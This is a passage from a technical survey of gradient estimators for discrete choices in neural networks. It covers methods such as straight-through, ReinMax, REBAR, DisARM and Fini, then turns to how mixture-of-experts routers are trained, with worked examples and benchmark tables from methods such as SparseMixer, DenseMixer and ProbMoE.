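One test used a model that fills in Sudoku grids. At each step, the program adjusted the model's probabilities by gradient descent to reduce rule violations. With a barely trained model that solved 1% of puzzles on its own, REDGE raised the rate to 89%, while the best existing estimators reached the mid-80s. A variant of REDGE raised a well-trained model's rate from 90% to 93%. But when the program optimised the grid directly, without a model, the best estimators reached the mid-to-high 90s, higher than with the weak model, and REDGE and Gumbel-softmax lagged behind.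 In a test on guiding image generation, REDGE and plain straight-through did about equally well. REDGE's main advantage seems to be that it rarely does badly.

### Exact gradients for simple losses

He and Wu (2026), in *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation*, relax the requirement that the gradient estimate be exact on average for every differentiable loss. Their method, Fini, keeps the hard sample and has no temperature. It multiplies the slope of the loss at the sampled value by a weight. No set of weights could make the average exact for all differentiable losses, so Fini chooses weights that make it exact for every polynomial loss up to a chosen degree D. When many sets of weights meet this requirement, Fini takes the smallest, which He and Wu prove also has the lowest variance among the weights.

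For the toy gate, D = 1 gives straight-through and D = 2 gives ReinMax. D = 3 is impossible because the gate has only two outcomes, and the slopes of a cubic loss at two points don't determine the difference between its values there.

Suppose a network samples a whole number Z from a Poisson distribution with mean λ, and the parameter is log λ. The degree-2 weight is (Z + λ)/2. For the loss Z² at λ = 3, the exact gradient is 2λ² + λ = 21. The degree-1 rule, which uses a constant weight of λ, gives gradient estimates that average 18, while the degree-2 rule's estimates average 21. Gumbel-softmax would first have to cut off the possible counts at some maximum and treat each one as a separate option.

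Higher degrees can add variance. For the Poisson distribution, the variance of the degree-4 weight grows without limit as λ approaches zero. In experiments reported by He and Wu, low-degree versions matched or beat tuned alternatives and were faster in every runtime test.

### Reasoning with blended tokens

A language model normally samples a token and uses its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, as the next input. *Soft Thinking* (2025) skips the sampling and feeds in the average of all the embeddings, weighted by the model's probabilities. According to *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025), the model uses these averages only while reasoning, and switches to ordinary tokens to write a readable answer when the most likely next token is the marker that ends the reasoning.

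The lookup is a weighted sum, so a blend takes almost no extra computation. *Soft Thinking* reports higher first-attempt accuracy and shorter outputs on mathematics and coding benchmarks, without additional training. It attributes the gain to the model following several lines of reasoning at once, which a blend allows. The title of *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* contradicts that explanation.

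A blended token may not let a model follow several lines of reasoning. That would mean averaging the model's outputs over the possible tokens, but a blended token gives the output for the average embedding. The two are equal only if the rest of the model is linear in its input, and the toy gate showed how much they can differ. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) adds that models can't interpret every blend of embeddings, and that reasoning may degrade or start repeating when a blend is unlike anything in training.

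Blended tokens are also difficult to train with a policy gradient. The probabilities determine each blend, so repeated attempts at a question produce the same reasoning and leave no sampled alternatives to compare. *SofT-GRPO* uses Gumbel noise to make the blends random, so that reinforcement learning can score them.

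## How the estimators compare in bias and variance

The table shows results for the toy gate at p = 0.2, where the exact gradient is 0.016. The last column gives the typical error of one estimate, √(bias² + variance).

| Estimator | Average | Standard deviation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed branch only | 0 | 0 | 0.016 |
| Score-function, no baseline | 0.016 | 0.113 | 0.113 |
| Score-function, leave-one-out, two runs | 0.016 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
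| Straight-through | −0.080 | 0.128 | 0.160 |
| ReinMax | 0.016 | 0.212 | 0.212 |
| Gumbel-softmax, T = 1 | −0.023 | 0.058 | 0.070 |
| Gumbel-softmax, T = 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

Differentiating only the executed branch gives the smallest typical error but never moves the gate, so the error of a single estimate is a poor way to rank these methods. Training adds up thousands of small steps. Over N steps, the average gradient moves a parameter about N times as far as in one step, while the noise moves it only about √N times as far. The average gradient eventually outweighs the noise, so the score-function estimator closes the gate despite being noisy, while straight-through opens it.

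### When a biased estimate trains better

Changing the target in the toy loss from 0.45 to 2 makes straight-through the better choice. The loss is then 1 if the gate opens and 4 if it stays shut, so the gate should open. Suppose 101 gates each have this loss and the program measures only the total. The exact gradient for each gate is −0.48. Straight-through averages −0.576, with a standard deviation of 0.128 and a typical error of 0.16. The score-function estimator has a standard deviation of 4.8 even with the best constant baseline, so matching the typical error of a single straight-through run requires averaging 900 runs.

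The straight-through estimator has a bias of −0.096 for both targets. That is six times the size of the gradient when the target is 0.45 and a fifth of it when the target is 2. With a target of 2, the bias only makes the steps slightly too long, and training still ends with every gate open.

With enough runs, the unbiased estimator becomes more accurate than the straight-through estimator. Its typical error falls to 0.096 after 2,500 runs, and the straight-through estimator's error never falls below that, however many runs are averaged.

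### Control variates, REBAR and RELAX

Unbiased estimators become more competitive if something removes their noise cheaply. A control variate is a second quantity g, computed in the same run as the estimate, whose average is known. The program subtracts g's deviation from that average:

new estimate = old estimate − η × (g − average of g).

The deviation averages to zero, so a fixed weight η adds no bias. With the best η, the variance is 1 − ρ² times the original, where ρ is the correlation between g and the old estimate. A correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% of the variance, and 0.5 leaves 75%. Subtracting a baseline is a simple use of a control variate, where g is the score, which averages to zero, and η is the baseline.

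REBAR, the method of Tucker and colleagues, uses a relaxation to build a control variate that responds to the sampled choices. For the toy gate it works as follows:

1. Draw noise, and compute the hard gate h and the soft gate x from it.
2. Redraw the noise from the values that would have produced the same h, and compute a second soft gate x′.
3. Return (h − p) × (L(h) − ηL(x′)) + η × (slope of L(x) in a − slope of L(x′) in a).

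The terms containing η average to zero. Since x and x′ have the same distribution, their average losses have the same derivative with respect to a. The slope of L(x) estimates this derivative directly. For x′, changing a affects both the probability of h and the value redrawn once h is fixed. The score term accounts for the first effect and the slope of L(x′) for the second, so together they cancel the slope of L(x) on average.

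This holds at any temperature, so the temperature affects only the variance, and the program can tune it along with η during training. A relaxation that would train the network badly on its own can still serve as a correction if its losses follow the hard ones, but they may not. At T = 1, an open toy gate has a soft value between 0.5 and 1, so its loss ranges from 0.0025 to 0.3025, while the hard gate's loss is always 0.3025. A lower temperature brings the soft and hard losses closer together but makes the slopes noisier.

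RELAX, which Grathwohl and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaces the relaxed loss with the output of a small helper network. The estimate stays unbiased whatever the helper computes, so the helper can be trained to minimise the estimator's variance. RELAX uses the helper's gradient instead of the loss's, so it also works when the loss is available only as a number from outside the network.

### Coupled samples

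DisARM, a 2020 method for two-way choices, reduces variance without a relaxation. It runs the network twice with deliberately opposed samples and estimates the gradient from the difference between the two losses. In Arya and colleagues' description, the program draws one uniform number ω for each gate, opens the gate in the first run if ω is below p, and opens it in the second run if ω is above 1 − p.

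At p = 0.2, the toy gate's outputs differ in 40% of these pairs, compared with 32% for two independent samples. The estimate is 0.04 when they differ and 0 when they match, so its mean is 0.016 and its standard deviation is 0.020, slightly lower than the leave-one-out method's 0.023. At p = 0.5, the two outputs always differ, so the estimate for a single gate is exact.

The advantage nearly disappears when many gates share one loss, because the other gates also change between the two runs and their effect on the loss remains in the difference. In a toy example with 101 gates, both methods have a standard deviation of about 0.16.

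The methods differ in how often they run the part of the network after the choice:

| Method | Forward runs per estimate | Needs the slope of the loss | Biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-function, running baseline | 1 | No | No |
| Leave-one-out, two samples | 2 | No | No |
| DisARM | 2 | No | No |
| RELAX | 1, plus 2 of the helper | No | No |
| REBAR | 3, two of them soft | Yes | No |
| Straight-through or ReinMax | 1 | Yes | Yes |
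| Gumbel-Rao | 1, plus redrawn softmaxes | Yes | Yes |

Straight-through also needs a backward pass, but training the later layers requires one anyway. REBAR's soft runs can take much more compute than its hard run if the options are experts.

### A test on small autoencoders

Wang and Bui measured bias, variance and final results on the same kind of model, a discrete variational autoencoder. An encoder turns an image of a handwritten digit into a few categorical variables, and a decoder reconstructs the image from sampled values of those variables. The loss is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of the images, so lower is better. They trained models of six sizes for 160 epochs each. The smallest has four variables with eight options each, which makes 4,096 combinations, few enough to compute the exact gradient.

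After training the smallest model for 50 epochs, Wang and Bui held a batch of images fixed and drew 1,024 gradient estimates. The standard deviation was 7.400 for ReinMax and 2.733 for straight-through. When they computed ReinMax's midpoint from the most probable option instead of the sampled one, the standard deviation fell to 2.873, which confirms that the midpoint causes most of the noise. But this change raised the bias too much for the variant to work in practice.

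ReinMax-Rao and ReinMax-CV are two less drastic repairs. ReinMax-Rao replaces the noisy half of ReinMax with a Gumbel-Rao estimate. ReinMax-CV keeps that half and adds a control variate, which is the difference between a straight-through Gumbel-softmax estimate and its Gumbel-Rao average.

To measure bias, Wang and Bui averaged the 1,024 estimates and computed the cosine similarity between this average and the exact gradient, which is 1 when the two point the same way. ReinMax had the highest similarity, followed by ReinMax-CV and then ReinMax-Rao, and all three beat the older estimators. Among these three, ReinMax-Rao had the lowest variance and ReinMax the highest. In theory a control variate leaves the average unchanged, so ReinMax-CV should have matched ReinMax on bias. Wang and Bui attribute the gap to the usual Gumbel-Rao code, which ignores how the redrawn noise depends on the parameters.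 Cosine similarity does not measure errors in the gradient's length, and they took all these measurements on models trained with ReinMax.

The next table gives the loss on test images for four of the six sizes:

| Estimator | 4 variables, 8 options | 12 variables, 16 options | 8 variables, 64 options | 30 variables, 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-through | 137.01 | 114.46 | 115.45 | 136.45 |
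| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax | 128.72 | 102.71 | 106.03 | 101.74 |
| Gumbel-Rao | 127.62 | 111.28 | 113.71 | 103.97 |
| ReinMax | 127.27 | 100.86 | 103.35 | 100.80 |
| ReinMax-Rao | 126.60 | 100.32 | 102.76 | 101.01 |
| ReinMax-CV | 126.63 | 100.57 | 102.96 | 100.49 |

Plain straight-through was much less noisy than ReinMax but had the highest loss at all six sizes. Switching to ReinMax lowered the loss by 10 to 36. The two repairs lowered it by at most another 0.7, and at one size (24 variables with four options) ReinMax without them was still the best. On this benchmark, removing most of the bias lowered the loss far more than removing the added noise.

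Wang and Bui conclude that estimators with lower variance and more bias suit complex problems with many dimensions, while those with less bias and higher variance suit simple problems. Their evidence seems thin. ReinMax-Rao did best with 16 and 64 options per variable, which fits their conclusion, but it also narrowly did best on the smallest model and did worse than ReinMax on the model with 30 variables.

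Both repairs, like Gumbel-Rao itself, average over 100 redraws and run about three times slower than the other methods. The losses don't reflect this extra time because all methods trained for the same number of epochs. A gain of 0.7 might disappear if the methods were compared at equal running time.

An estimator using the same information as ReinMax probably can't remove much more bias. Wang and Bui tried unequal weights on the two slopes that ReinMax averages, and equal weights worked best. A more accurate rule such as Simpson's would need the slope at the midpoint between two options, an input that the decoder never receives in use. The other rule they consider needs second derivatives, which are impractical to compute in large networks.

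All the older methods in the comparison are biased estimators related to straight-through, so the study doesn't show whether REBAR, DisARM or a well-chosen baseline would have done better.

### Simulations of discrete events

Simulations in biology test the estimators on much longer chains of choices. The Gillespie algorithm simulates chemical reactions exactly, one at a time. At each step it draws a waiting time and then picks which reaction happens, with probabilities that depend on the current number of molecules.

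In *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization*, Vilar and Saiz (2026) use straight-through Gumbel-softmax for these picks, so the simulation itself stays exact. They recovered the rates of a two-reaction system with an error of 0.09% and those of a genetic oscillator with an error of 1.2%. They also fitted recordings from a real cell membrane with only two ion channels, too few to smooth out the jumps. Their largest model, a simulated gene network with 203,796 parameters, classified handwritten digits with 98.4% accuracy.

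They argue that training needs a useful downhill direction but not an unbiased gradient. The results support this, with one qualification. The largest model used soft choices in the forward pass as well as the backward pass for the first 16 of its 80 epochs, because single molecular changes were too coarse to lower the loss early in training.

Much of Vilar and Saiz's success may come from fast simulation. They used temperatures as low as 0.000003, where the noise is severe, and averaged over many parallel runs on a graphics processor that simulates 1.9 billion steps per second. They call the gradient effectively unbiased at low temperatures, which seems too strong because, for a two-way choice, its average approaches that of ReinMax, which is exact only for a quadratic loss.

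Arya and colleagues show that an unbiased method can also handle a Gillespie simulation, using a model of one gene with four unknown rates. They pair each simulation with a copy at slightly different rates, share most of the random draws between them, and concentrate on the rare cases where they diverge. After accounting for the extra running time, the method reduced variance by a factor of 19 to 370 compared with a score-function estimator that already had a control variate. With the same compute budget, its fitted models had relative squared errors of 0.1% to 0.2%, compared with 26% for the score-function method.

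An epidemic model gives the clearest case of harmful bias. Quera-Bofarull and colleagues warn that straight-through's bias can be "substantial" when individual random events greatly change the course of a simulation. They simulated 2,000 people and compared the gradients from four estimators with the measured effect of small parameter changes. All four were accurate when everyone could infect everyone else, because one extra case then changes the infected share of the population by only 1/2,000, and the later computation is almost linear in each person's infection.

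When each person in the simulation had about ten contacts, the straight-through estimator's gradients grew until they were wrong by orders of magnitude, while those of straight-through Gumbel-softmax shrank towards zero. With so few contacts, one extra case greatly changes a person's risk, and the errors probably multiply as infections lead to further infections.

Only an unbiased method from the software package StochasticAD stayed accurate throughout. It follows both the executed run and an alternative in which one random outcome flips, and it weights the alternative by how readily a small parameter change would cause the flip. For the toy gate, this gives 0.02 if the gate is shut and 0 if it is open, which averages to the exact value of 0.016. Quera-Bofarull and colleagues used ten samples per estimate, so the method took ten times as much computation as straight-through. A smoothed version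 with less variance followed the correct values for about ten time steps and then drifted.

### From small benchmarks to large models

Both tests of the epidemic model used the same people, rules and number of random draws, so the number of choices alone can't explain why straight-through failed. How far the later computation is from linear in each choice matters at least as much. If it is close to linear, straight-through is accurate and its noise grows little with the number of choices, so it is hard to improve on. If it is strongly curved, an unbiased method is safer, but only if there is enough compute to run the extra forward passes needed to average out the noise from the other choices.

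A developer can check the curvature on a small version of a model by computing the exact gradient for a few inputs, or by changing a parameter slightly and measuring the change in the average loss. This is more informative than a published ranking, because the margins vary even among small benchmarks. ReinMax had a large advantage over straight-through on autoencoders, but an advantage of only about two percentage points on ListOps.

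The autoencoders have roughly a million weights and sample at most 30 variables, all at once. A large language model with experts in 32 layers makes at least 32 choices for each token, and each layer's choices change the inputs to the next. More choices make score-function estimates noisier, and chained choices can compound straight-through's bias, so both kinds of method could do worse than on the autoencoders. A forward pass also takes far more compute, which is a disadvantage for REBAR and DisARM. But a large training batch averages the gradient over many thousands of tokens, which reduces noise but not bias.

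The calculations of noise and forward passes should also apply to large models, since they don't depend on the task. The ranking of estimators on autoencoders is weak evidence about which would train a large model best, particularly because that comparison included no unbiased method.

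## Whether a router needs feedback from experts it did not run

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces one large block of a language model with many smaller experts. OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters, has 64 experts in each of its 16 layers and runs 8 of them per token, so it uses only about 1 billion parameters for each token. The router, the small network that picks the experts, gets no information about what the other 56 would have produced. Most training programs do without this information. Some newer methods estimate it or run extra computation to collect it, and others train the router by a separate rule.

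### How gate weights train the router

The router multiplies a token's hidden state (the list of numbers that represents the token at that layer) by one vector per expert, which gives each expert a score. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Top-k routing runs the k experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its probability, or gate weight:

layer output = Σ pᵢ × (output of expert i), summed over the selected experts.

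The selection has a slope of zero, like any argmax, but the gate weights vary smoothly with the scores, so gradients reach the router through them. *ProbMoE* (Zhao, Shao and colleagues, 2026) splits the router's gradient into a term for changes in the gate weights and a term for changes in the selection. Conventional training drops the selection term, which is zero except at a tie, where the output jumps.

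The router depends heavily on this multiplication. Liu, Gao and Chen (2023), in *Sparse Backpropagation for MoE Training*, left it out of a translation model, so the layer returned the expert's output unscaled. Training went much worse, and with six experts it also became unstable.

Suppose a router gives three experts probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only expert 1 runs, with its probability as its gate weight. The backward pass computes the slope of the loss with respect to this weight by taking the dot product of expert 1's output and the loss gradient at the layer's output. Suppose the slope is −1, so a larger weight would lower the loss. Raising expert 1's score raises its probability at a rate of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while raising the other two scores lowers it at rates of 0.15 and 0.10. Multiplying these rates of change by −1 gives score gradients of −0.25, 0.15 and 0.10. Gradient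 descent therefore raises the score of the expert that ran and lowers the other two.

Suppose all three experts had run, and the slopes for their gate weights were −1, −3 and 0. The gradient for each score is the expert's probability times the difference between its slope and the probability-weighted average slope of −1.4.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
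| Slope of the loss in its gate weight | −1 | −3 | 0 |
| Score gradient if only expert 1 runs | −0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Score gradient if all three run | 0.20 | −0.48 | 0.28 |

The gradient for expert 1 changes sign. With full information, descent would lower its score and raise expert 2's.

Setting the slopes of experts 2 and 3 to zero in the same formula gives the third row of the table. Selected-only training therefore compares expert 1 with no output at all, and expert 1 is clearly better. But the third row is the correct derivative of the computation that ran, and the last row is the derivative for a layer that blends all three experts. Neither row gives the effect of switching to expert 2. A first-order estimate of that effect is 0.3 × (−3) − 0.5 × (−1) = −0.4, an improvement.

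Many models also divide the selected experts' gate weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1. If only one expert runs, its weight is then always 1, whatever its score (for example, 0.5/0.5 = 1). Because this weight is constant, its slope is zero and the router gets no gradient from the loss. *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by skipping this normalisation when only one expert runs.

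With two selected experts, the normalised weights are 0.625 and 0.375, and the score gradients are 0.47, −0.47 and 0. These gradients compare experts 1 and 2 directly but carry no information about expert 3. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), which describes a model at the trillion-parameter scale, keeps the normalised weights in the forward pass and uses the slope of the full softmax in the backward pass. This straight-through rule also gives unselected experts' scores a gradient. The layer's formula still sums only the selected experts' outputs, so the unselected ones appear to count as zero, as in the example.

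### Noise as a source of feedback

Selected-only gradients can correct a bad route if the other experts sometimes run. For example, a router might sample one expert according to the probabilities instead of always taking the top one. Expert 1 runs 50% of the time, and the score gradients are then −0.25, 0.15 and 0.10. Expert 2 runs 30% of the time, and they are 0.45, −0.63 and 0.18. Expert 3 runs the other 20% of the time, and they are all zero. If the loss gradient at the layer's output is the same in every run, the average score gradients are 0.010, −0.114 and 0.104, which have the same signs as those from full feedback.

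Liu and colleagues derived what seems to be the best theoretical reason to expect conventional training to work. When the router samples its expert, conventional training computes the part of the gradient that goes through the gate weight and omits the part that goes through the sampling probabilities. The computed part is also a first-order approximation of the omitted part. If the loss is linear in the layer's output, the two parts are equal, so conventional training gets exactly half the true gradient, which points in the right direction.

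However, it relies on more exploration than most routers do. The Switch Transformer, an influential design that runs one expert per token, multiplies each expert's score by a random number close to 1 and picks the expert with the highest result. If the factors range from 0.9 to 1.1 and the top score is 2.0, an expert with a score of 1.7 can sometimes win, but one with a score of 1.5 cannot. Liu and colleagues found that sampling from the full softmax made training worse. This is probably because it sends too many tokens to experts that handle them badly.

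### Load balancing

Without a correction, routing tends to collapse onto a few experts. An expert that runs often gets more training, so it improves and the router picks it even more. The usual correction is an extra loss,

balance loss = N × Σ fᵢPᵢ, summed over all N experts,

where fᵢ is the share of assignments that went to expert i and Pᵢ is the router's average probability for it. The backward pass treats fᵢ as a constant. If one expert has 70% of the assignments, its probability has the largest coefficient in the sum, so descent moves probability away from it. This gives every expert's score a gradient on every token, but the gradient has no information about which expert would handle the token best.

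Shares computed from a small batch are also noisy. A batch that contains only computer code may need the same few experts for most tokens, and balancing every batch separately penalises this. Chen and colleagues replace each share with a function of a running average of the router's probabilities. In their experiments, this produced more even expert use and better benchmark results than the standard loss.

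A newer method adds a bias to each expert's score when selecting experts and leaves the gate weights unchanged. After each update, the program raises the bias by a fixed amount for every expert that received less than its share of the tokens, and lowers it for the others. No gradient from a balance loss reaches the router.

Balancing can supply some of the missing feedback. In the example, the scores of experts 1 and 2 differ by log(0.5/0.3) = 0.51. If expert 1 is overloaded and expert 2 is underused, lowering expert 1's bias and raising expert 2's by 0.001 per update closes the gap in 256 updates. Expert 2 then processes the token, and because its output is useful, the resulting gradient of −0.63 raises its score. However, the bias rule responds to each expert's total load, not to whether the expert would be useful for a particular token.

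### Routers align with their experts

*Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva, 2026) gives another reason why a router may need little feedback from experts it did not run. When a token with hidden state x goes to an expert, the gradients for that expert's router vector and for each row of its input weights are all scalar multiples of x. Over training, the router vector and these rows accumulate weighted sums of the same hidden states, so they tend to line up.

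They tested this on the last token of 1,000 Wikipedia titles in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B. In all three models, selected experts with higher router scores also had stronger internal responses. They then removed the component along the router's direction from the selected experts' inputs, one OLMoE layer at a time, without changing the routes. In 15 of 16 layers, this raised the loss by 1.6 to 54 times the median increase from removing other directions derived from the same experts' weights.

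Their most direct test removes gradients from routing. Each expert keeps a running average of the hidden states it has received, and each token goes to the experts whose averages are most similar to it, while a bias term balances the load across experts. They compared this "K-Means router" with learned routers in models with 1 billion parameters trained on 50 billion tokens. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

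| Routing rule | Training perplexity | Excess load on the busiest expert |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, with balance loss | 15.09 | 53% |
| Learned, with biases | 15.01 | 8% |
| K-Means, with biases | 15.40 | 4% |

Perplexity was only 2.6% higher with K-Means routing than with the better learned router. Most of the router's benefit in this model therefore doesn't require a gradient from the loss, let alone one from experts that did not run. The gap was widest for rare words and for tokens that were hard to assign, where a learned comparison between experts would be most useful.

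The balance loss also made the router vectors more alike. Their average cosine similarity was 0.57 to 0.63 in the three layers tested, compared with 0.13 to 0.32 under the bias rule. Ahrac and colleagues attribute this to the balance loss pushing every router vector along every token's hidden state.

This alignment makes the three-expert example less worrying. If expert 1 keeps receiving similar tokens, training on them may make it the best choice, even though expert 2 was better at first. However, a router and its experts would also align if the tokens were divided poorly, so alignment alone is not evidence that the routes are good.

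### Estimating the gradient from one expert

Unlike the ordinary straight-through estimator, Liu and colleagues' SparseMixer does not need to run every expert. It uses the loss with no expert output as its baseline, so it compares the sampled expert's output with zero.

SparseMixer then estimates the difference between the loss with the expert's scaled output and the loss with no output, using the slope of the loss halfway between the two outputs. With the toy gate's loss, (y − 0.45)², and an expert that contributes y = 1, the true difference is 0.1. The slope is 1.1 at y = 1 but 0.1 at y = 0.5, so the halfway slope gives the exact difference, as ReinMax's average did.

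SparseMixer halves the expert's output in the forward pass and doubles the router's gradient to obtain the slope at the midpoint. When Liu and colleagues halved the output for every token, training was disrupted because the later layers received outputs that they wouldn't receive after training. SparseMixer therefore halves the output only when the sampled expert isn't the router's first choice.

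The experiments compared Switch Transformers with 2 to 16 experts, with and without SparseMixer. On English-to-German translation, the models with SparseMixer reached the same training loss in 40% to 50% fewer updates. SparseMixer raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 28.17 to 28.72 with two experts and from 27.81 to 28.08 with sixteen. A model without experts scored 28.33, so with SparseMixer the two-expert model beat it but the sixteen-expert model did not. In models pretrained on text, SparseMixer raised average scores on a set of language tasks by 0.4 to 0.7 points.

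SparseMixer's gains come only partly from its better gradient estimate. The method also changes how the router samples experts and adds a trainable scale to their outputs, and both changes improved training. *GRIN* (2024) applies a second version of the method to a larger model, but it also changes how the experts are distributed across processors and stops dropping tokens when an expert is full.

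### Filling in or running the absent experts

DefaultMoE, from *Dense Backpropagation Improves Training for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), replaces the zeros for experts that did not run with default vectors, each a running average of that expert's past outputs. Suppose the defaults for experts 2 and 3 give slopes of −2 and −0.5 in the example. The average slope is then −1.2, and the score gradients are 0.10, −0.24 and 0.14. These have the same signs as the full gradient and need no extra expert runs. But an expert's default is the same for every token, so it doesn't capture when the expert is unusually good for a particular token.

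DenseMixer runs every expert during training to get their real outputs. The layer's output uses only the top k, but a straight-through rule in the backward pass lets the router learn from the rest too. After training, only the top k run. During training, each forward pass needs eight times as many expert runs for OLMoE, and fifteen times as many for a model that selects 4 of 60 experts. Zhao and colleagues also measured substantially higher memory use than for conventional training.

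*Dense Training, Sparse Inference* (2024) includes all the experts in the layer's output during training, so the router gets its complete gradient. An added loss encourages the router to use the experts evenly across tokens but to concentrate on a few for each token. After training, only the top experts run for each token. This saves computation at inference but not during training, and the later layers have to work with outputs from fewer experts than they were trained on.

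DenseMixer's benefit varies between models. He, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning*, fine-tuned four models on a set of mathematics problems and averaged accuracy over seven tests:

| Model | Conventional | DenseMixer | ExpertCondenser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 56.4 | 60.0 | 63.3 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 65.3 | 70.4 | 73.1 |
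| OLMoE | 65.2 | 67.6 | 70.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 80.1 | 80.7 | 81.7 |

ExpertCondenser, the paper's own method, always runs two chosen experts, still weighted by the router, and uses biases to concentrate the remaining tokens on experts that suit the task. Its router gets no feedback from experts it did not run, yet the method had the highest average on every model. With a second training set, DenseMixer no longer helped OLMoE (67.3 against 67.4). Researchers often tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, but the results suggest that the lack of this feedback is not the main obstacle in fine-tuning.

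### Sampling sets of experts

ProbMoE, published in June 2026, treats the selected set of experts as one random choice. The router's scores give every set of k experts a probability, and training samples a set from this distribution. If two of the three experts in the example run, the set {1, 2} has probability 48%, {1, 3} has 32% and {2, 3} has 19%. Adding the probabilities of the sets that contain each expert gives selection probabilities of 81% for expert 1, 68% for expert 2 and 52% for expert 3.

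The forward pass runs only the sampled experts. The backward pass uses another straight-through rule, replacing each yes-or-no selection with the expert's selection probability. Computing these probabilities by listing every possible set of experts would be impractical for large layers, since there are about 4.4 billion ways to choose 8 of 64 experts. A step-by-step calculation gives the exact probabilities in time proportional to the number of experts times the number selected. After training, the router always uses the most probable set.

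ProbMoE doesn't use feedback from experts that did not run. The paper's formula sums over all experts, but the published algorithm keeps only the sampled experts' weights. The score of an expert that did not run can still change because the selection probabilities depend on one another, and the router gets feedback on that expert's output when a later sample includes it. ProbMoE therefore supports exploration more than it supports running every expert.

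Zhao and colleagues separated the effects of sampling and the backward rule by fine-tuning OLMoE on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with three random seeds. Sampling reached 50.2% accuracy when combined with the selection probabilities but only 46.6% with DenseMixer's backward rule, so exploration helps only if the backward rule suits it.

They also compared gradients on a synthetic layer that selects 5 of 10 experts, which is small enough to compute the exact gradient over all 252 sets. ProbMoE's average error was 0.097 and DenseMixer's was 0.135, where 0 means the estimate points in the same direction as the exact gradient. Results varied widely across the ten seeds, with spreads of 0.066 for ProbMoE and 0.100 for DenseMixer. The exact gradient also appears to be that of the loss averaged over sampled sets, an objective that ProbMoE was built for but DenseMixer does not train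 on.

### Soft and ReLU routing

ReMoE avoids the jump in the output when an expert enters or leaves the selection. It uses max(0, score) as the gate weight and skips every expert whose weight is zero, so an expert's contribution shrinks to zero before the expert is dropped. But the weight is flat below zero, so a skipped expert's score still gets no gradient from the loss on that token. The number of active experts also varies and must be controlled separately.

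*LD-MoLE* (Zhuang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) points out that ReLU routing can leave a token with no expert. Its router subtracts a threshold from the scores, sets negative results to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. With scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a sparsity setting of 0.7, the threshold is 0.25 and the weights are 0.83, 0.17 and 0. The router always keeps at least one expert, and a small network chooses the sparsity setting for each token. The paper reports the best average scores among the fine-tuning methods it compared, but its experts are small add-ons to an existing model and take much less compute than full experts.

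Soft MoE sends blends of tokens to the experts instead of blending experts for each token. Every expert runs, but only on a fixed number of blends, which limits computation. This is difficult to use in a language model because a blend containing later tokens would reveal the text the model has to predict. Zhuang and colleagues note that Lory, another fully differentiable design, performs worse than top-k routing.

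Smoothness alone does not seem to improve pretraining. In *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, Brogueira, Treviso and Couceiro (2026) trained matched models that differed only in the function that turns scores into probabilities. At 1 billion parameters, validation loss was 3.232 with the ordinary softmax and 3.240 to 3.244 with three functions that can assign exact zeros. The differences are small, but softmax also did best at 300 million parameters. All four routers still selected the top two experts for each token, so the experiment didn't completely remove the selection step.

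### One fine-tuning comparison

Zhao and colleagues compare most of these methods on Qwen1.5-MoE, which selects 4 of 60 experts in each layer. All the results except ProbMoE's come from DenseMixer's online code repository. Higher scores are better.

| Method | Mathematics | Law | Translation | Code | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen router | 53.4 | 33.0 | 32.8 | 35.2 | 38.3 |
| Conventional | 53.3 | 29.5 | 30.0 | 32.8 | 39.0 |
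| DefaultMoE | 51.0 | 31.2 | 24.0 | 33.2 | 38.4 |
| SparseMixer | 1.3 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| ReMoE | 46.3 | 25.5 | 17.0 | 33.0 | 25.8 |
| DenseMixer | 55.0 | 30.8 | 33.8 | 34.0 | 41.0 |
| ProbMoE | 53.3 | 34.4 | 39.2 | 35.0 | 44.4 |

Leaving the router unchanged beat conventional training on four of the five tasks. Gradients from only the selected experts may have damaged a router that already worked. Alternatively, fine-tuning may barely need to change the routes, in which case a better gradient would help little.

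SparseMixer's collapse is probably weak evidence about how well it works for pretraining. It is meant for models that sample one expert from the start, but here it was applied to a model already trained on fixed sets of four. Switching the model to ReMoE involves a similar change of routing rule.

The law, translation and summary tests have only 100 examples each, and a language model graded the answers, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. On the 1,319 mathematics problems, ProbMoE scored 4.3 points higher than conventional training when used with OLMoE, but no higher when used with Qwen.

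### Choosers with their own training rule

A model can avoid the missing gradient by choosing experts with a rule that the loss does not train. Hash routing is the simplest case. A fixed table assigns each vocabulary item to an expert, so there is no router to train and the load can be balanced in advance. But the table ignores context, so "bank" goes to the same expert in a text about rivers as in one about finance. K-Means routing is also independent of the loss, but it uses the hidden state, which depends on the context. The bias rule is only partly independent, because the loss trains the scores and a separate counter corrects the load.

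A router can also learn by ordinary supervised training if it is given targets. *Exploiting Activation Sparsity with Dense to Dynamic-k Mixture-of-Experts Conversion* (2023) starts with a trained dense network and splits its layers into experts. All the experts' outputs are available at that point, so a router can learn to predict their size by minimising the squared error. The network then runs the experts with the largest predicted outputs. Skipping an expert with a tiny output is fairly safe, though a large output isn't necessarily useful.

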